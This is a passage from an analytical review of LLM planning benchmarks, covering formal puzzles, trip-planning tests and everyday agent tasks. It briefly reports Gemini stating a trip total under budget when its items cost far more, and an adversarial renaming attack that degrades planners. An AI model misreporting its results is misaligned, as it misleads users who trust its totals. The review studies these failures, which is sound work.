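The scoring explains some of this, because an answer earned nothing unless it listed every possible action and no others. A classical planner needs the full list, since leaving out an action might mean missing the only solution. But a model that writes a single plan needs only one useful action at each point, and o1-preview chose an action that led one step closer to the goal 80% of the time. Its 26% score on finding where a plan breaks is also misleading, since 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position.

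Kokel and colleagues also capped answers at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the gpt-oss models, which left little room for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without extended reasoning, on six of the eight skills. On listing possible actions, R1 scored 5% and V3 scored 21%. R1 may have scored lower because the cap cut off its reasoning before it reached an answer, though the gpt-oss models gained little from their higher cap.

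In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on the same questions with different reasoning budgets. A statistical analysis of the scores pointed to two separate abilities. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to work out which actions are possible and what they change. There was much less improvement in the ability to work out what can ever be reached and which facts must be true at some point in every plan. That weakness would matter most for recognising that a task is unsolvable.

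#### Sliding tiles

GPT-5 did badly on the 8-puzzle, which children can solve. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order, which never takes more than 31 moves. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B on 50 random positions, without tools. GPT-5-Thinking failed on 92% when the prompt gave only the rules, and on 70% when the prompt also demonstrated a simple search. Llama solved none, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one, usually failing because it wrote an impossible move.

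The researchers let the models continue from the last legal position up to three times, and gave them the length of the shortest solution from there as a hint. This cut GPT-5-Thinking's failure rate from 70% to 32%, but each solved puzzle took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens.

In the next test, a program listed the legal moves, so the models no longer had to work them out. The model picked a move, and the program updated the board. No model solved any puzzle this way. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial, which ended the attempt under the rules.

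Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models are poor at choosing moves even when they don't have to track the board, but the set-up makes that hard to judge. Each prompt contained the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, but no plan or record of earlier positions. A model therefore had to plan afresh at every turn, and two sound plans for the same board can begin with moves that undo each other. The ban on revisiting a position also applied when models wrote a whole solution at once, although VAL would accept a plan that revisited one.

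These models seem to find long plans made of independent parts easier than short plans whose steps interfere with each other. This may explain why they had trouble producing whole solutions to the 8-puzzle even though GPT-5 succeeded on far longer plans. In Spanner or Childsnack, progress on one part rarely undoes another, while almost every move in the 8-puzzle can disturb tiles that were already in place. GPT-5's score of 15 out of 45 in Sokoban fits this pattern.

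#### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The most public argument began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses on hard puzzles. The researchers, at Apple, tested models on steadily larger versions of Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocksworld and River Crossing. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with their non-reasoning counterparts, and also tested o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Models had 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens.

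Models without extended reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Past some size, neither kind solved any puzzles. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned to solve problems in a general way.

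One criticism invalidates part of the evidence. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three, the size Apple used for larger groups. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition that a boat for $k$ people, where $k$ is less than four, can take at most $2k-1$ pairs across, so the limit for a boat of three is five pairs. Any model would score zero above that limit, so those scores don't measure its ability to find a plan.

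Critics also blamed the length of the answers. The *Comment* applies the formula for independent errors to an answer of 10,000 tokens, where even 99.99% accuracy per token gives only a 37% chance of success. The Tower of Hanoi results don't fit well with other critics' argument that the models ran out of tokens. Eight disks take 255 moves, which should fit in a few thousand tokens, and the models of the time already failed at about that size. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with 30,000 tokens and also found that the token limit was not the main constraint.

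So the collapse was real, but it is weak evidence about how well models find plans. When Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the full procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at about the same puzzle size. The models were failing to carry out a known method over many steps. The models tested were also from early 2025, and the version of GPT-5 that wrote the 1,729-step plan was released that August.

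### Are valid plans computed or recalled?

A model could produce a valid plan by remembering either the solution to that task or a recipe for the whole domain. New tasks all but rule out remembered solutions, since training text is unlikely to contain the answer for a random arrangement of hundreds of blocks.

It is harder to rule out that a model is following a known recipe. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues often found the familiar strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the towers. The model still has to adapt this strategy to the task and keep track of every block, and it can't rely on a recipe in domains that have none.

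Obfuscation replaces the names in a task with random strings, so that a model can't use them to recall a known method of solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer obfuscated tasks than tasks with the original names, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with the original names and none after obfuscation. Dependence on names has thus fallen along with the overall failure rate.

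In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 Blocksworld tasks with different shares of the names replaced.

| Names replaced | Tasks without a valid plan (of 40) |
|---|---|
| None | 13 (32.5%) |
| 25% | 15 (37.5%) |
| 50% | 21 (52.5%) |
| 75% | 25 (62.5%) |
| All | 24 (60%) |

The model gave an answer every time, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions as the names disappeared. With only 40 tasks, small differences between rows mean little, but the overall rise is considerable.

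Debnath and colleagues compare this with the difficulty built into a task, which they measure by the length of its shortest plan. A decades-old planning technique estimates that length by ignoring that actions can make facts false. Its ranking of tasks had an average correlation of 0.93 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. The estimate can't predict the effect of renaming, because the shortest plan stays the same length whatever the names are. The researchers open their paper by saying that language models perform poorly at classical planning, which is no longer true of the best models. The finding that names matter separately from structure agrees with the results of Corrêa and colleagues.

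Scores can drop under obfuscation even if the original plans didn't come from memory, because a name like "load" indicates what an action is for and random strings are harder to keep apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks, which suggests that it was compensating for the missing meaning. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues replaced only the names of objects in their tests, reasoning that disguising the action names would test symbol manipulation instead.

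A small drop in score on disguised tasks does not prove that memory played no part, because a model may still recognise the domain. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, but it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. If recognition were keeping the score up, the score should have fallen more in the unrecognised domains. Instead, the model solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is good evidence against simple recall of the domain, although a model might recognise a domain without writing its name.

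*Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) shows how much recognizing a disguised task can help a weaker model. On one set of such tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini produced valid plans 60% of the time, and 98% of the time when the researchers asked it to translate the strange names back into meaningful ones. GPT-4 had gained little from a ready-made dictionary, but o4-mini could create its own and use it. The paper also reports renamings that sharply lowered the success of two other reasoning models, Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b, especially in Blocksworld. A good score with random strings therefore doesn't guarantee a good score with every set of names.

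Researchers can also look for plans inside a network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a small network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error and had not been programmed to search. They could read from its internal activity where it was going to walk and which way it was going to push the boxes. These plans developed over successive rounds of computation, and when the researchers altered them, the network's moves changed accordingly.

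*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a more limited kind of planning in a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, its internal activity already represented words that could end the line, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to another rhyme. The model chose a goal and worked towards it, but over only a handful of words and with no preconditions to track. The Sokoban network's planning was much closer to what a formal task requires, but that network was not a language model.

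## Tests with everyday plans: budgets, timetables and preferences

People who ask a chatbot for a plan usually want something like a week in Italy for under €2,000, or an hour when five colleagues are all free. These requests aren't written in a formal language like PDDL, and many different answers could be acceptable. Researchers therefore list the constraints for each request, such as the budget and the museums' opening hours, and use a program to check the plan against them.

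Failure rates on these tests are often higher than on formal tasks. A plan with a dozen constraints fails if it breaks any one of them, and in some tests it also fails if it overlooks needs the traveller never stated.

### From constraints to pass rates

Many studies of trip planning use the measures from *TravelPlanner* (2024), which has two groups of constraints. *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) counts eight "commonsense" constraints, such as following a possible route and not booking the same venue twice, and five "hard" constraints, such as the budget and the accommodation's rules. The hard constraints come from the request, and not every request includes all five.

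Suppose a test has $N$ requests. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the system returns a complete plan for request $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $C_i$ be the constraints that apply to that request, and let $x_{ic}$ be 1 if the plan satisfies constraint $c$ and 0 otherwise. A missing plan satisfies nothing. Then:

$$\text{delivery rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d_i$$

$$\text{micro pass rate} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{c \in C_i} x_{ic}}{\sum_{i} |C_i|}$$

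$$\text{macro pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\prod_{c \in C_i} x_{ic}$$

The micro pass rate pools the constraints of all the plans and gives the share that the plans satisfy. The macro pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint. Researchers usually calculate both rates separately for the commonsense and the hard constraints. The final pass rate combines the two groups:

$$\text{final pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} d_i \prod_{c \,\in\, C_i^{\text{common}} \cup\, C_i^{\text{hard}}} x_{ic}$$

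Even recent models sometimes fail to deliver a plan. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of planning for several people at once, 4–9% of runs with GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.5-Flash ended without a plan. With Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max, 13–27% of runs ended because the model kept repeating the same tool calls.

An agent's micro pass rate can be much higher than its final pass rate. If each plan has 13 constraints and satisfies each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the micro pass rate would be 95%, but the final pass rate would be only $0.95^{13}$, or about 51%.

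As with the steps of a long plan, errors cause fewer plans to fail when they are concentrated in the same plans. A hundred such plans break 65 constraints in total, so as few as five plans or as many as 65 could fail.

Real violations tend to cluster in the same plans, but not very strongly. The table uses results that Bui and colleagues list for the eight commonsense constraints on TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests. Each system is a program that uses one or more language models to plan trips. The middle column is the micro rate raised to the eighth power.

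| System | Micro pass rate | Macro rate if errors were independent | Actual macro rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 85.8% | 29% | 40.5% |
| DeepTravel (Qwen3-8B) | 93.3% | 57% | 60.6% |
| HiMAP-Travel (Qwen3-8B) | 94.6% | 64% | 67.0% |

A micro rate can also be lower than the macro rate. On the hard constraints, HiMAP-Travel has a micro rate of 50.5% and a macro rate of 66.1%, presumably because it did worse on requests with many hard constraints, which count for more in the micro rate.

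### TravelPlanner since 2024

TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests that vary in trip length and number of hard constraints. Of these, 1,000 are for testing, 180 for validation and 45 for training. In the full version, an agent searches databases of flights, accommodation, restaurants and attractions, then writes a day-by-day itinerary. An easier version gives the model all the information at the start.

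In 2024, an agent using GPT-4-Turbo had a final pass rate of 0.6% on the full version. The figure became well known, and *CRAFT* (2026), which describes a route-planning system, still cites it as evidence that language models are unreliable as direct planners. Later results show that it is a poor guide to how current systems perform.

| System | Requests | Final pass rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
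| GPT-4-Turbo agent (2024) | 1,000 test | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| ATLAS with Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 1,000 test | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepTravel with Qwen3-8B (2026 run) | 1,000 test | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| HiMAP-Travel with Qwen3-8B (2026) | 1,000 test | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| TriFlow with GPT-4o (2025) | 180 validation | 91.1% | 8.9% |

The highest TravelPlanner score comes from *TriFlow* (2025), which uses an older model, GPT-4o from 2024, inside a program that builds the itinerary in stages and revises it up to eight times. Systems that pass the constraints to a solver score about as well. TravelPlanner scores therefore measure the whole system and don't show how much language models alone have improved. TriFlow's final pass rate falls to 80% on the hardest requests.

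Small differences between scores deserve caution. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (Nimasha, Wijerathne and colleagues, 2026) gives a final pass rate of 25% in one table and 20% in another for what appears to be the same GPT-4o baseline.

Agents tend to exceed their budgets late in a trip. When Bui and colleagues had an agent plan five-day trips day by day, it was within budget 98% of the time on the first day, 76% on the third and 42% on the fifth. They argue that the model attends less to the original budget as search results accumulate in its context. Some decline is expected because spending adds up over the trip. But their own system, which plans the days separately and uses a program to track spending across them, was still within budget 91% of the time on the fifth day, so most of the decline was avoidable.

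*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) puts the flight connections, travel times or calendars in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for anything. The benchmark has three kinds of task. In trip planning, the model orders a list of cities so that a direct flight connects each to the next. In meeting planning, it schedules meetings with friends who are available at different times and places. In calendar scheduling, it finds a time when everyone is free. GPT-4 solved 31.1% of the trip tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8%, but no model reached 5% on trips with ten cities.

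*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash now leave little room for improvement on this test. The smaller GPT-5-mini scored 88% on calendars, 24% on meetings and 2% on trips. Oddly, this 2025 model did much worse on trips than GPT-4. The test requires an exact match with a reference answer, so differences in prompting or formatting may partly explain the gap.

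### TREK: one set of plans, several failure rates

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 800 trip requests. Of these, 533 are solvable, and the agent should refuse the rest and say why. Agents use tools like those of a travel website to search a database of 212,530 invented flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. An agent can make up to 15 tool calls, including the one that submits the plan. Calls to a tool that gives the minimum travel time between two places don't count toward this limit.

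Each request gives the cities, the number of days and the budget. Most requests also name one or more types of traveller, such as elderly people or a family with children. The budget is 2–10% above the cost of the cheapest reference plan in half of the solvable tasks, and 35–80% above it in the other half.

Fixed rules score every plan, and no language model acts as judge. A plan succeeds only if it passes every check that applies:

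- The plan includes everything the request named, a bed for every night away and an activity in every city where the traveller stays.
- Every flight, hotel, attraction and car exists in the database.
- The plan covers all the required cities.
- The total cost is within the budget.
- Each visit falls within opening hours and lasts long enough.
- The traveller has enough time to get from each event to the next.
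- The bookings have facilities that suit the type of traveller.

The scoring program calculates the cost from the database and ignores the agent's reported total, which can be wrong. *TravelEval* (2026) describes a plan in which Gemini reported a total of 2,930 yuan, just under the limit of 3,000, but the listed items added up to 5,420.

GPT-5.6 did best, passing every check on 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks. The next best agent, which used Kimi-K2.5, scored 17.1%. The median was 6.6%, and the weakest agent never succeeded. Each agent attempted each task only once, but the gap between first and second place is too large to be sampling error.

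The table shows how much the failure rate depends on what counts as failure. Kimi-K2-Thinking is the median agent.

| What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan includes something that isn't in the database | 5.1% | 13.1% | 5.4% |
| A visit breaks the opening-hours rules, or there is too little time between events | 13.7% | 73.5% | 85.9% |
| The plan misses a request, a city, the budget or a need of the traveller | 49.3% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
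| Any of these | 53.8% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

Qi and colleagues call a plan "fully feasible" only if it passes every check, which makes 53.8% of GPT-5.6's results infeasible. In ordinary use, an infeasible trip is one that nobody could take as written or that the traveller can't afford. GPT-5.6 broke the timing rules on 13.7% of tasks, booked something nonexistent on 5.1% and went over budget on 5.3%. Some plans probably had more than one of these faults, so between 14% and 24% of the results were infeasible in this narrower sense. Most of the remaining failures are trips that a person could take but that lack something the request stated or implied.

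The timing rule is itself a convention. For a distance of $d$ kilometres, the minimum number of minutes between two events is

$$t_{\min} = \min\big(\max(45,\; 15 + d),\; 180 + 60d/700\big).$$

The first part covers travel by land at 60 km/h with a 15-minute allowance, and the second covers flying. Even two museums next door to each other need 45 minutes between visits, so a plan that leaves half an hour is counted as physically impossible. GPT-5.6's true rate of impossible trips may therefore be somewhat lower than the rate in the table.

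Missing information doesn't explain these failures, since the free tool gives agents the same minimum travel times that the scoring program uses. Qwen3-Next-80B used the tool on 95.6% of tasks and still failed the travel-time check on 93.8% of the tasks where that check applied. Fitting a whole day around several travel times requires planning, which is harder than looking one up.

More computation didn't reliably help. GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per task, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used 270,000 and succeeded on 4.9% of tasks. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which reasons at length, did worse than Kimi-K2.5, but these are different versions of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

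The results also understate what the best systems can do. Qi and colleagues had no access to Claude models where they ran the tests, they used the same simple agent program for every model, and stronger models have come out since. The relation between the rows of the table would still hold, because it follows from the definitions.

### When one booking constrains the next

A planner can handle some constraints one at a time. A traveller who wants Italian food, for example, can pick any Italian restaurant without affecting the flight. Other constraints interact. For example, booking a museum for 10:30 delays lunch, which may rule out the only afternoon tour.

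*WorldTravel* (2026) tests planning under interacting constraints with 150 tasks in Berlin, Vienna, Rome, Barcelona and Florence. The researchers collected real opening hours, prices and advice on how long visits take. They closed off some time slots, often until only one itinerary worked. If visit $i$ ends at time $f_i$, travel takes $\tau_{ij}$ and the next venue asks visitors to arrive $\delta_j$ early, the next visit can't start before $f_i + \tau_{ij} + \delta_j$. It must also begin in an available slot, fit within opening hours and last long enough.

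GPT-5.2 satisfied all of these timing constraints on 32.7% of the tasks, the best result of ten models. Its score fell to 19.3% when it had to read the information from images of web pages instead of text. Five people with graduate-level education scored 77.9% on a sample of 30 tasks.

GPT-5.2 broke 21.9% of the timing constraints on average. If it had broken them independently, it would have satisfied every constraint on only about 11% of tasks with nine constraints. Its actual success rate was much higher, which suggests that violations clustered more than they did in TravelPlanner, plausibly because one bad booking can disrupt everything after it.

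Success rates fell steeply as the number of timing constraints grew. The middle column below shows the average success rate across models in the text version. The last column shows what the rates would be if each extra constraint lowered the first success rate by the same factor.

| Timing constraints in the task | Actual success rate | Expected from compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% | 36% |
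| 8–9 | 18.3% | 27% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% | 19% |

With 12 or more constraints, the success rate was 3.1%. *WorldTravel* calls this a limit on models' planning capacity at about ten constraints. The drop is faster than compounding predicts, but a fixed limit isn't the only explanation. Tasks with more constraints may also have fewer valid itineraries, which would make them harder even for a planner that kept track of every constraint. The point where success drops sharply also varies by model. GPT-5.2 stayed above 40% with up to nine constraints and scored 13.5% with ten or eleven, where GLM-4.6 scored zero.

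Another result makes it doubtful that difficulty depends simply on how tightly the bookings constrain each other. *WorldTravel* measures this tightness by the number of fixed appointments. On the 30 tasks with the most appointments, GPT-5.2 succeeded 36.7% of the time, slightly more often than on the full set. Its score didn't change when the researchers gave it all the times and durations for these tasks in a structured list, so that it no longer had to search. A modest improvement could have gone unnoticed with only 30 tasks, but missing information clearly didn't cause most of the failures.

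*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test to shopping for several products at once. An agent has to find the relevant information itself, choose items that each meet their own requirements, and keep the whole purchase within its limits. Checking each item separately isn't enough, because sensible choices can still exceed the budget together. The paper reports that even the leading models of the time struggled with such tasks and with planning multi-day trips.

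### Needs that the traveller didn't state

In TREK, GPT-5.6 most often failed to suit its plans to the type of traveller. It failed this check on 53.7% of the tasks where the check applied, compared with 13.3% for travel times, its next highest failure rate. The check was also among the two most common failures for all 15 agents. Qi and colleagues conclude that unstated needs are the main obstacle for the best models.

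The request states the type of traveller but not the facilities that the type implies, which the researchers listed themselves. For elderly travellers, a hotel passes if it has at least one of several features, including lifts, grab bars and dietary breakfast options. For business travellers, an attraction needs high-speed Wi-Fi. Agents are told that such needs count towards the score, and they can look up each venue's facilities with the search tools, but they have to guess which ones are on the list.

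Some of these rules are reasonable, since an inaccessible hotel could ruin a disabled traveller's trip. But in TREK an otherwise perfect plan for a business traveller can fail because a museum has slow Wi-Fi, though few business travellers would reject a museum for that. A plan has to satisfy the rules for every type of traveller named, in every city and for each kind of booking they cover, so the doubtful rules have many chances to cause a failure. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are their own interpretation of travellers' needs. Fifteen annotators gave the reference plans an average of 4.25 out of 5 for realism, but nobody rated the agents' plans, so it is unknown how many of the failures a real traveller would mind.

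Without this check, GPT-5.6's success rate could have been higher, but still below 86%. It met the timing rules on 86% of tasks, and some of those plans had other faults. The 46.2% is best understood as how often the agent satisfied both the explicit request and one research group's idea of what the traveller would want.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the traveller in more detail in *Trip+*. They tested 18 models in 153 conversations about trips in 40 Chinese cities, with 570 user messages in all. The agent sees a profile that includes the traveller's budget, interests and preferred pace. During the conversation, the user changes the request or something goes wrong, such as bad weather or a closure.

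Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the best plans overall. On scales where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 for producing an itinerary that could be carried out, 0.90 for meeting explicit requirements, but only 0.64 for matching the preferences in the profile. As requirements accumulated in conversations where the user's circumstances kept changing, its score for preserving earlier requests fell, reaching 0.71 by the fourth message.

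Chen and colleagues had four language models go through each itinerary in the role of the traveller to judge what the trip would be like. No model's plans scored above 0.52. Pacing problems, such as crowded schedules or too little rest, appeared in 99% of Gemini's plans, and fatigue appeared in 97%.

Rates that high are hard to interpret. The itineraries may be exhausting, since a model that tries to include every requested sight may leave little time to rest. But a standard that nearly every plan fails doesn't show which plans are worse than others, and the language models judging the plans have no experience of getting tired. Human reviewers checked the judges' reasoning on 50 cases but didn't take the trips. Scoring professionally planned trips on the same scale would help to show whether the problem lies in the plans or the standard.

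### What an invented world leaves out

The prices and timetables in TREK's invented database never change, whereas real listings would go out of date within days. The researchers can therefore prove that a task is solvable, and anyone can repeat the test.

But in an invented world, correct knowledge can count as an error. Asked for a trip to Istanbul and Thessaloniki, Amazon's Nova-Pro scheduled visits to Hagia Sophia and the White Tower. Both are famous landmarks in those cities, but neither is in TREK's database, so the plan failed for including nonexistent places. The visits would have suited a real tourist, but the agent had broken its instructions to use only what the search tools returned.

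Such databases also make planning easier in some ways. Every record is correct, nothing sells out between the search and the booking, and flights are never late. *CRAFT* points out that TravelPlanner and similar tests look up travel times in a table, so a system can get a perfect score without working out a route. High scores on these tests therefore don't guarantee plans that work on real roads.

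*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) draws its tasks from the records of a Chinese map service, which makes the requests more natural. Such requests rarely come with a complete list of constraints, so a language model grades the answers, which makes a failing score harder to interpret.

Planning for space missions avoids part of this trade-off, because many of its constraints come from physics and a program can check whether a plan satisfies them. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on such missions and notes that few tests of agents require a physically realistic plan that a program can check.

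## Tests of agents that act step by step

In most of the tests described so far, the agent submits a complete plan, which is then checked. An agent that works one action at a time can notice its mistakes and adapt to surprises. It can also do damage before it has worked out a plan, because every action takes effect immediately. The agent can reverse some mistakes, such as driving the truck away without the package, but not others, such as emailing the wrong customer.

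In one large test from late 2026, the best agents failed nearly four in ten attempts at everyday tasks. In another, no agent finished a long project. Bad planning explains some of these failures, but it is hard to measure how many.

### Planning first or planning along the way

In the test environment of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, an agent with enough calls can always match an offline planner by writing a complete plan and then following it. The agent makes four read-only calls, which return everything an offline planner's prompt contains: an overview of the task, the objects, the possible kinds of action and the current state.

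A plan with $n$ actions takes $n + 5$ calls this way, including a final call to submit the result. The researchers allowed 20 calls or three times the length of the shortest plan, whichever was greater, and every valid plan that the models wrote offline fit within the limit. If a model does worse online, the cause must therefore lie in how the agent presents the task to the model, what the agent looks at, or when it decides to act, rather than in the environment.

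The study has 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains. Three domains are familiar from the planning literature: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), carrying balls between rooms with a robot, and delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. The two new domains are distributing internet traffic among servers and assigning hospital patients to beds. The models read a description in plain English, and a program checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. The shortest plans for the solvable tasks have between 2 and 63 actions.

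Four models attempted every task once with each of six offline prompting methods and three online agent designs, for a total of 1,800 attempts. The table shows the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved.

| Method | What the method adds | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Offline* | | | | | |
| Direct | Nothing: one request for a plan | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
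| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning before the plan | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | A sketch of subgoals before the plan | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
| Step-Back | A list of the task's rules before the plan | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Self-Refine | Rounds of self-criticism and revision | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts | A search that compares partial plans | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
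| *Online* | | | | | |
| ReAct | Reasoning, then one call per turn | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Reflexion | ReAct, plus notes on malformed calls | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Critic | ReAct, plus a review of every action | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

These figures do not describe current frontier models. The researchers chose models without extended reasoning because others had designed the prompting methods and agents for such models.

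GPT-4o's failure rate was 22.5% with the best offline method and 60% with the best online one. Every model did worse online, and the four models' combined results were also worse online in each of the five domains.

Prompting made less difference than the choice of model. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's success rate by 20 percentage points but didn't help Flash-Lite, and none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 40 tasks, a method needed a gain of at least 25 points to reach significance, so some of the smaller gains may be real. Tree of Thoughts looks worst, because it used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success rates of three models.

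The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, and they never checked it in 58% of the attempts in which they took any action. Their instructions advised them to check when unsure and warned that an impossible action would end the attempt. Precondition violations ended 84% of the failed online attempts at solvable tasks.

Failing to look can't explain why the agents did worse online, though, because an offline planner can't look at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents commit to actions before they have a complete plan, relying on beliefs about the state that they seldom check. This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by requiring an agent to write out a whole plan before its first action, which none of the three designs did.

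Using a second model call to review each action didn't help either. The reviewer had only the information the agent already had and couldn't check the state itself. Precondition violations ended about two thirds of attempts with or without the review, and the share of attempts that ran out of calls rose from 0.6% with plain ReAct to 15%. The results for Reflexion are weak evidence about the original method, which lets an agent retry a whole task after reflecting on a failure. The researchers removed the retries because an agent in real use can't always try again after a dangerous mistake.

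One impossible action ended an attempt, so the agents also had no chance to read an error message and try something else. If they had been allowed to continue, GPT-4o would probably have solved more than 40% of the tasks.

### Current models on everyday work

The tests of current models use more realistic tasks but lack the formal model that could prove whether each action was possible. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks derived from patterns in more than ten million requests to personal assistants. The typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, such as emails, calendars, receipts and saved web pages. Some files are out of date or contradict each other, and some are phishing emails.

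Ninety of the tasks have a list of criteria, about eight on average, and the agent has to meet all of them. Roughly half of the criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of a reply. Code grades the other ten tasks.

Koc and colleagues tested 19 models in November and early December 2026. They ran each model in five harnesses, the programs that connect a model to files and tools, but omitted one pairing of model and harness. Each pairing made three attempts at each task at each of three effort levels, for a total of 84,600 attempts.

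GPT-6 Astra did best, failing 37.5% of its attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 failed 38.1%, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 38.6%, and the average across all models and harnesses was 57.1%. Models usually failed less often at higher effort settings. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, failed 49.5% of attempts at its lowest setting and 33.6% at its highest.

*Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes an earlier release of the results, which covered 53,100 attempts by 12 models and had the same top score.

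The choice of harness mattered little across the full range of models, as agent design had for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. A model's score typically varied by 8 points between harnesses, while scores within a harness varied by 48 points between models. Among the five best models, which score similarly, the two differences were about equal, at 10 points between harnesses and 8 between models.

Retrying a failed task helps less than the average success rate suggests. GPT-6 Astra passed at least one of three attempts on 75% of tasks and all three on 49%. If every attempt had an independent 62.5% chance of success, those figures would be about 95% and 24%. The failures are therefore concentrated on particular tasks.

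In all, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety criterion. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) gives 15.7% for the November release, which had fewer models. Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% still failed a safety one. These rates don't measure harm, because a safety failure can be an omission, such as a proposed schedule that leaves out collecting a child from school, and Koc and colleagues did not rate how serious each failure was.

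The grading is also imperfect. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, judged the 90 tasks with written criteria. People who graded a sample of 278 decisions without seeing its verdicts agreed with it 90% of the time. They agreed with 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, including only ten of its 17 fails on safety criteria. These errors could make the failure rates too high or too low. The judge was wrong about a larger share of its fails than of its passes, but ordinary grading probably has many more passes than fails, so wrong passes could still outnumber wrong fails.

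#### Longer projects

The tasks in *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) are much longer than those in ShellBench. The test has 32 everyday projects, collected from people with varied backgrounds and set in a simulated world with 70 web applications. Each project can take thousands of steps, and its subtasks depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. Programs check the final state of the simulated world, and graders use written criteria to check the files the agent produced.

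No system finished a whole project. The strongest model completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more elaborate one.

The standard for completing a project is demanding, so failing every project is less bad than it sounds. Each project has an average of 195 scoring criteria. A system with an independent 99% chance of meeting each one would meet all 195 in only 14% of projects. The result for subtasks is more informative, and it is still poor.

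Chua also tested some of the subtasks separately, with the same scoring criteria, and agents did substantially better on them than within a complete project. Accumulated errors are one likely reason, since a wrong figure early in a project can spoil a later subtask that the agent otherwise does correctly. A long history of earlier work might also distract the model. The comparison shows that results on separate subtasks overstate how well agents handle a whole project, but it doesn't show which of these effects is responsible.

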